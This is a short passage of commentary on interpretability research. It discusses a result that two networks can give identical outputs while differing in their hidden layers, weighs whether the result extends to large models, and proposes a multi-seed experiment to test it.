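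Braun and colleagues showed that two networks can match on every output and differ inside, by drawing elephants in a hidden layer without changing the network's answers. In the picture networks, the difference arose without anyone designing it. It is much less certain that this result extends to large models. Training on one fixed picture doesn't show a network that a mouth can open, whereas a model that learns from millions of pictures sees open and closed mouths and may have to separate them. The comparison is also between gradient-based training and a process guided by human taste, so it leaves open how much two networks from ordinary training would differ. Both could be fractured in similar places. To find out, one could train many networks on the same picture from different seeds and compare their neurons with each other and with those of the bred network.
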